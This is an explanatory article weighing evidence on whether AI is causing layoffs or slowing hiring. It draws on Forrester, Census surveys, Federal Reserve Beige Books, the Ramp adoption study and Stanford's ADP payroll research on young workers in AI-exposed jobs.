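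The Financial Times looked at AI-related job cuts announced over the previous year and found that share prices rose the next day after fewer than half of the announcements. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies' shares did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. Many of the companies were software firms whose shares had already fallen in an AI-driven sell-off, so the announcements may not have caused the later losses. The result weakens the idea that blaming AI impresses investors, but executives may still believe that it does. Cappelli said that share prices once rose on news of layoffs, so companies announced "phantom layoffs" that they never carried out, until investors caught on.

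In January 2026, Forrester reported that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs did not have mature AI applications ready to fill the jobs. Tom's Hardware discussed the finding in an article on exaggerated claims about AI. This is more useful than an argument from motive, since a company can't have replaced people with a system it doesn't have. But it rules out only the claim that AI already does the work. A company with no working system may sincerely expect to have one next year, or may be cutting staff to pay for it. Forrester's "many" also leaves open how often the claim is true.

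Some of the people who accuse companies of AI-washing have an interest in promoting AI. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* cites press reports in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the technology investor Marc Andreessen made the accusation in early 2026. Andreessen called AI the "silver bullet excuse" for companies that were heavily overstaffed. Their remarks carry some weight because they don't make AI look more capable, but both men also benefit if the public blames managers rather than AI for layoffs.

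Over-hiring and AI can both contribute to the same layoff, though people who make the AI-washing argument often treat them as competing explanations. Suppose a company employs 1,200 people for work that needs 1,000, and new AI tools let 900 do it. The company cuts 300 jobs, 200 because of over-hiring and 100 because of AI. If it blames AI for all 300, it exaggerates AI's effect threefold, but a critic who says AI played no part is also wrong. If the company had kept the extra 200 people for years, AI may also explain why it cut them when it did. Something like this could have happened at Block, where Jack Dorsey named both causes.

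Pandemic over-hiring is also a less plausible explanation for layoffs at a consumer goods company or an insurer than at a technology firm, so it probably fits the November 2026 announcements less well than the earlier ones. The Oxford Economics and Forrester findings are from January 2026, and AI tools improved greatly during the year. A company that had nothing ready to replace its staff at the start of the year may have had something by the end. The findings are therefore strong evidence about the layoffs of 2025 but much weaker evidence about those of late 2026.

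### What companies report when they are not announcing layoffs

Confidential surveys show what companies report about AI when their answers won't be publicized. The broadest comes from the Census Bureau, which regularly asks a nationally representative sample of US businesses about AI. SIEPR found that only 5% reported any effect on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes similar results from a Census working paper covering late 2025 and early 2026, in which 18% of firms used AI and only 2% reported that it had reduced jobs. About two-thirds of the firms using AI mainly used it to help people with their tasks.

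Each firm counts equally in these percentages, whatever its size. Large companies are more likely to use AI and far more likely to announce layoffs in the thousands, so 2% of firms could employ a much larger share of workers. The share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

Executives report much the same. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% said their AI investments had so far neither changed headcount nor improved productivity. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from February 2026, executives in the US and Europe expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% over three years, or 70 jobs at a company of 10,000 people. Block had about that many employees when it cut some 4,000 jobs the same month.

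A more direct check is to track employment at companies after they start paying for AI. Ara Kharazian, Lisa Simon (chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs) and Ryan Stevens did this in a June 2026 study for Ramp, which manages business expenses. They found that firms adopting paid business AI grew their workforces by 10% over the next two years. The firms that spent most per employee drove the increase, although they should have been the ones to shrink if AI were generally replacing staff.

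The study does not show that AI created the jobs. Companies that are already growing have more money for new software, and Ramp's customers include unusually many technology firms. Some companies could also have cut heavily despite the 10% average. But the result makes it harder to believe that adopting AI normally leads to large layoffs. Simon told the Financial Times that she did not find the big layoff announcements "really that credible". She was more willing to believe that AI was helping companies manage with less hiring than usual.

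## Whether AI is slowing hiring

Simon's guess is close to the claim in Axios' January 2026 article that AI is part of the reason companies aren't hiring. This claim is harder to test than one about layoffs, because companies have to tell the people they lay off and official figures count them. An employer can decide not to fill a job without telling anyone, and nobody can identify the person who would have been hired.

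The BLS also counts hires, but it can't count the hires that companies would have made without AI. Researchers have to estimate that number, usually by comparing workers whom AI affects more with workers whom it affects less, and assuming that both groups would have done about equally well without it. The result depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. Asking employers avoids this problem, but only if they know how AI has changed their hiring and are willing to say so.

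### What employers tell the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve gathers employers' accounts eight times a year for the Beige Book. In October 2025, most of the Fed's 12 districts reported that more employers were reducing headcount because of weaker demand, uncertainty and, "in some cases", more investment in AI, according to Saphir's *US economic activity little changed, employment stable in recent weeks, Fed says*.

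In the November edition, more districts described employers limiting headcount through hiring freezes, attrition and hiring only to replace people who left than through layoffs. A few firms said AI had replaced entry-level positions or made existing workers productive enough to "curb new hiring", according to the passage quoted in Fortune's *The labor market feels so awful right now*.

By 2026 the reports were more mixed. The September edition of the Federal Reserve's *Beige Book* (2026) described both positive and negative effects of AI on the demand for workers. A month later, Ehsan (2026) reported in *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* that AI was causing job losses in five districts. In *美联储“褐皮书”*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Liu (2026) wrote that the latest *Beige Book*, from November 25, showed employment rising slightly, with only a few firms adding many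 people.

The Beige Book doesn't name the employers it quotes, which makes their accounts more credible than public announcements. The accounts are good evidence that some employers are hiring less because of AI. But they are almost no help in judging how much less, because the Federal Reserve doesn't choose the employers at random and a count of districts doesn't measure how many jobs went unfilled.

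### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Payroll records give a better idea of the size of the effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The Stanford researchers followed a fixed set of those firms, which employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026.

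They measured exposure using existing ratings, produced with the AI model GPT-4, of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups, which include software developers and customer service staff, with workers of the same age in the other three.

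Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If the first group had kept pace with the second, it would have had 110 workers for every 100 it started with. It had 89:

89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment among young workers was 19% below where it would otherwise have been. This is a shortfall against a comparison group, so it doesn't mean 19% of young workers lost their jobs. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

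The shortfall came from hiring, not from young workers in the most exposed jobs leaving or being dismissed more often. Their rate of leaving fell after 2022, at least as much as in the least exposed jobs, while a gap opened between the two groups' hiring rates. The January article described this kind of change.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to study how people use AI in different occupations. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, but not in the same way where they mostly use it to assist with their work. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce that difference, which makes AI a more plausible cause.

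### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The January article also listed higher interest rates and the hiring binge of 2021 and early 2022 as causes. Both fit the timing. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations was already declining between those dates. AI tools could do little in 2022, so something else must have started the decline.

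The payroll data show a similar pattern. Young people's employment in exposed occupations boomed relative to other jobs early in the pandemic, then lost ground. By November 2022, its relative position was roughly what it had been in 2018 and 2019. If the decline were only a correction after the boom, it should have stopped about there. Instead, the most exposed occupations fell about another 18 percentage points behind the least exposed, and the gap kept growing after interest rates stabilized and began to fall.

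Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations more directly. The 18-point gap barely changed when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, though their measure mostly reflects industries that produce goods and may miss how higher rates affected office jobs. The gap also changed little when they excluded computer occupations and shrank only slightly when they excluded technology firms, so over-hiring in technology can't account for most of it.

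Education matters much more. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and when the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. When they also included interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, small enough to be due to chance. The payroll data can't show whether something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt young graduates, or whether AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. In the second case, allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

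The gap may also be smaller at companies other than ADP's clients, which are larger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, in a large Census Bureau household survey. Within professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 23 and 21 points, so the finding is more reliable for these white-collar industries than for the whole economy.

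Two September 2026 studies of new graduates appear to conflict, but both could be right. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the most AI-exposed graduates had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment that summer, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. An average for all graduates would dilute losses among the most exposed, and a graduate who settles for a worse-paid job is not unemployed.

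AI probably explains part of the shortfall among young workers, but how much is unclear because the estimates depend heavily on the choice of comparison. The 19% figure is best treated as a rough upper limit on AI's effect.

### Why national figures show so little

The Yale Budget Lab looks for AI's effect on jobs by tracking the "occupational mix", the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the shares of the occupations most exposed to it should shrink. In the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, those shares remained steady. The mix as a whole was changing slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT.

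The lab's results have changed little since. In an update that Fortune (2026) reported in February, the lab called anxiety about AI's effects on the labor market "largely speculative". Its October 14, 2026 analysis found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This is strong evidence against a large, economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. It is much weaker evidence about entry-level hiring, as the researchers themselves accepted in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. They wrote that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would detect a house burning down. An occupation can also keep its share of the workforce while its youngest workers disappear, if it employs more older ones. Something like this happened at ADP's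 clients. Total employment there grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%:

1.04 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 0.98

The most exposed occupations' share of all jobs shrank by only about 2%, even though their youngest workers did much worse than that.

The national figures in the SIEPR brief also show little sign of an AI effect. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most AI-exposed workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. The whole labor market seems to have weakened, mostly for other reasons. But surveys generally classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job is in neither group.

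In the Ramp study, which SIEPR also cites, employment grew 10% at firms that adopted AI, but AI could still have slowed hiring if those firms would have grown faster without it. For example, if a company would have expanded its workforce by 15% without AI but expanded it by only 10% after buying AI tools, AI reduced its hiring even though its employment rose.

Comparing firms that use AI with other firms does not fully solve the problem, since the adopters may have been growing faster anyway. If they take customers from competitors, their growth adds no jobs nationally. And a firm that hasn't yet bought AI may already be leaving jobs unfilled because it expects to buy it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several of these difficulties to explain why such comparisons have not settled AI's effects.

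A hypothetical example shows how AI can have a large effect on young workers while national employment figures barely change. In an economy of 1,000 workers, 50 are young people in AI-exposed jobs. Over three years, 10 of the 50 leave and, because of AI, their employers don't replace them. Meanwhile, employers elsewhere add 20 jobs.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
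| Young workers in AI-exposed jobs | 50 | 40 | −20% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 970 | +2% |
| All workers | 1,000 | 1,010 | +1% |

Total employment has grown and nobody has been laid off, but one group has lost a fifth of its jobs. These proportions are close to those at ADP's clients. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in jobs more exposed to AI in November 2022, so the affected group was less than 6% of the sample.

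### How much of the January article holds up

The small size of this group also limits how much of the hiring slowdown AI can explain. At ADP's clients, hiring rates have fallen since 2022 for every age group and at every level of AI exposure, and AI is an unlikely reason for a company to hire fewer cleaners or manual laborers. Higher interest rates and a weaker economy are more plausible causes of this broad slowdown. However, interest rates do not seem to explain why young people in exposed jobs have done worse than their peers.

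The January article's weaker claim, that AI is partly to blame for slow hiring, is therefore reasonable for young people trying to enter exposed occupations. The article was also right to look at hiring instead of firing, and the two functions it singled out, customer support and engineering, fit the payroll data well. Its stronger claim, that AI is a big part of the reason, goes too far for the country as a whole. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, gave a more accurate summary in 2025, when he said that AI was having some effect but was "not the main thing driving it". He called this view "a bit of a guess" (quoted by Axios that October).

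Brian Elliott's estimate that hiring had fallen by about half refers to new hires, while Stanford's 19% shortfall covers everyone employed, so the shortfall can't be used to check his estimate. If few people leave a company, it can halve its hiring for some time before its headcount falls by much.
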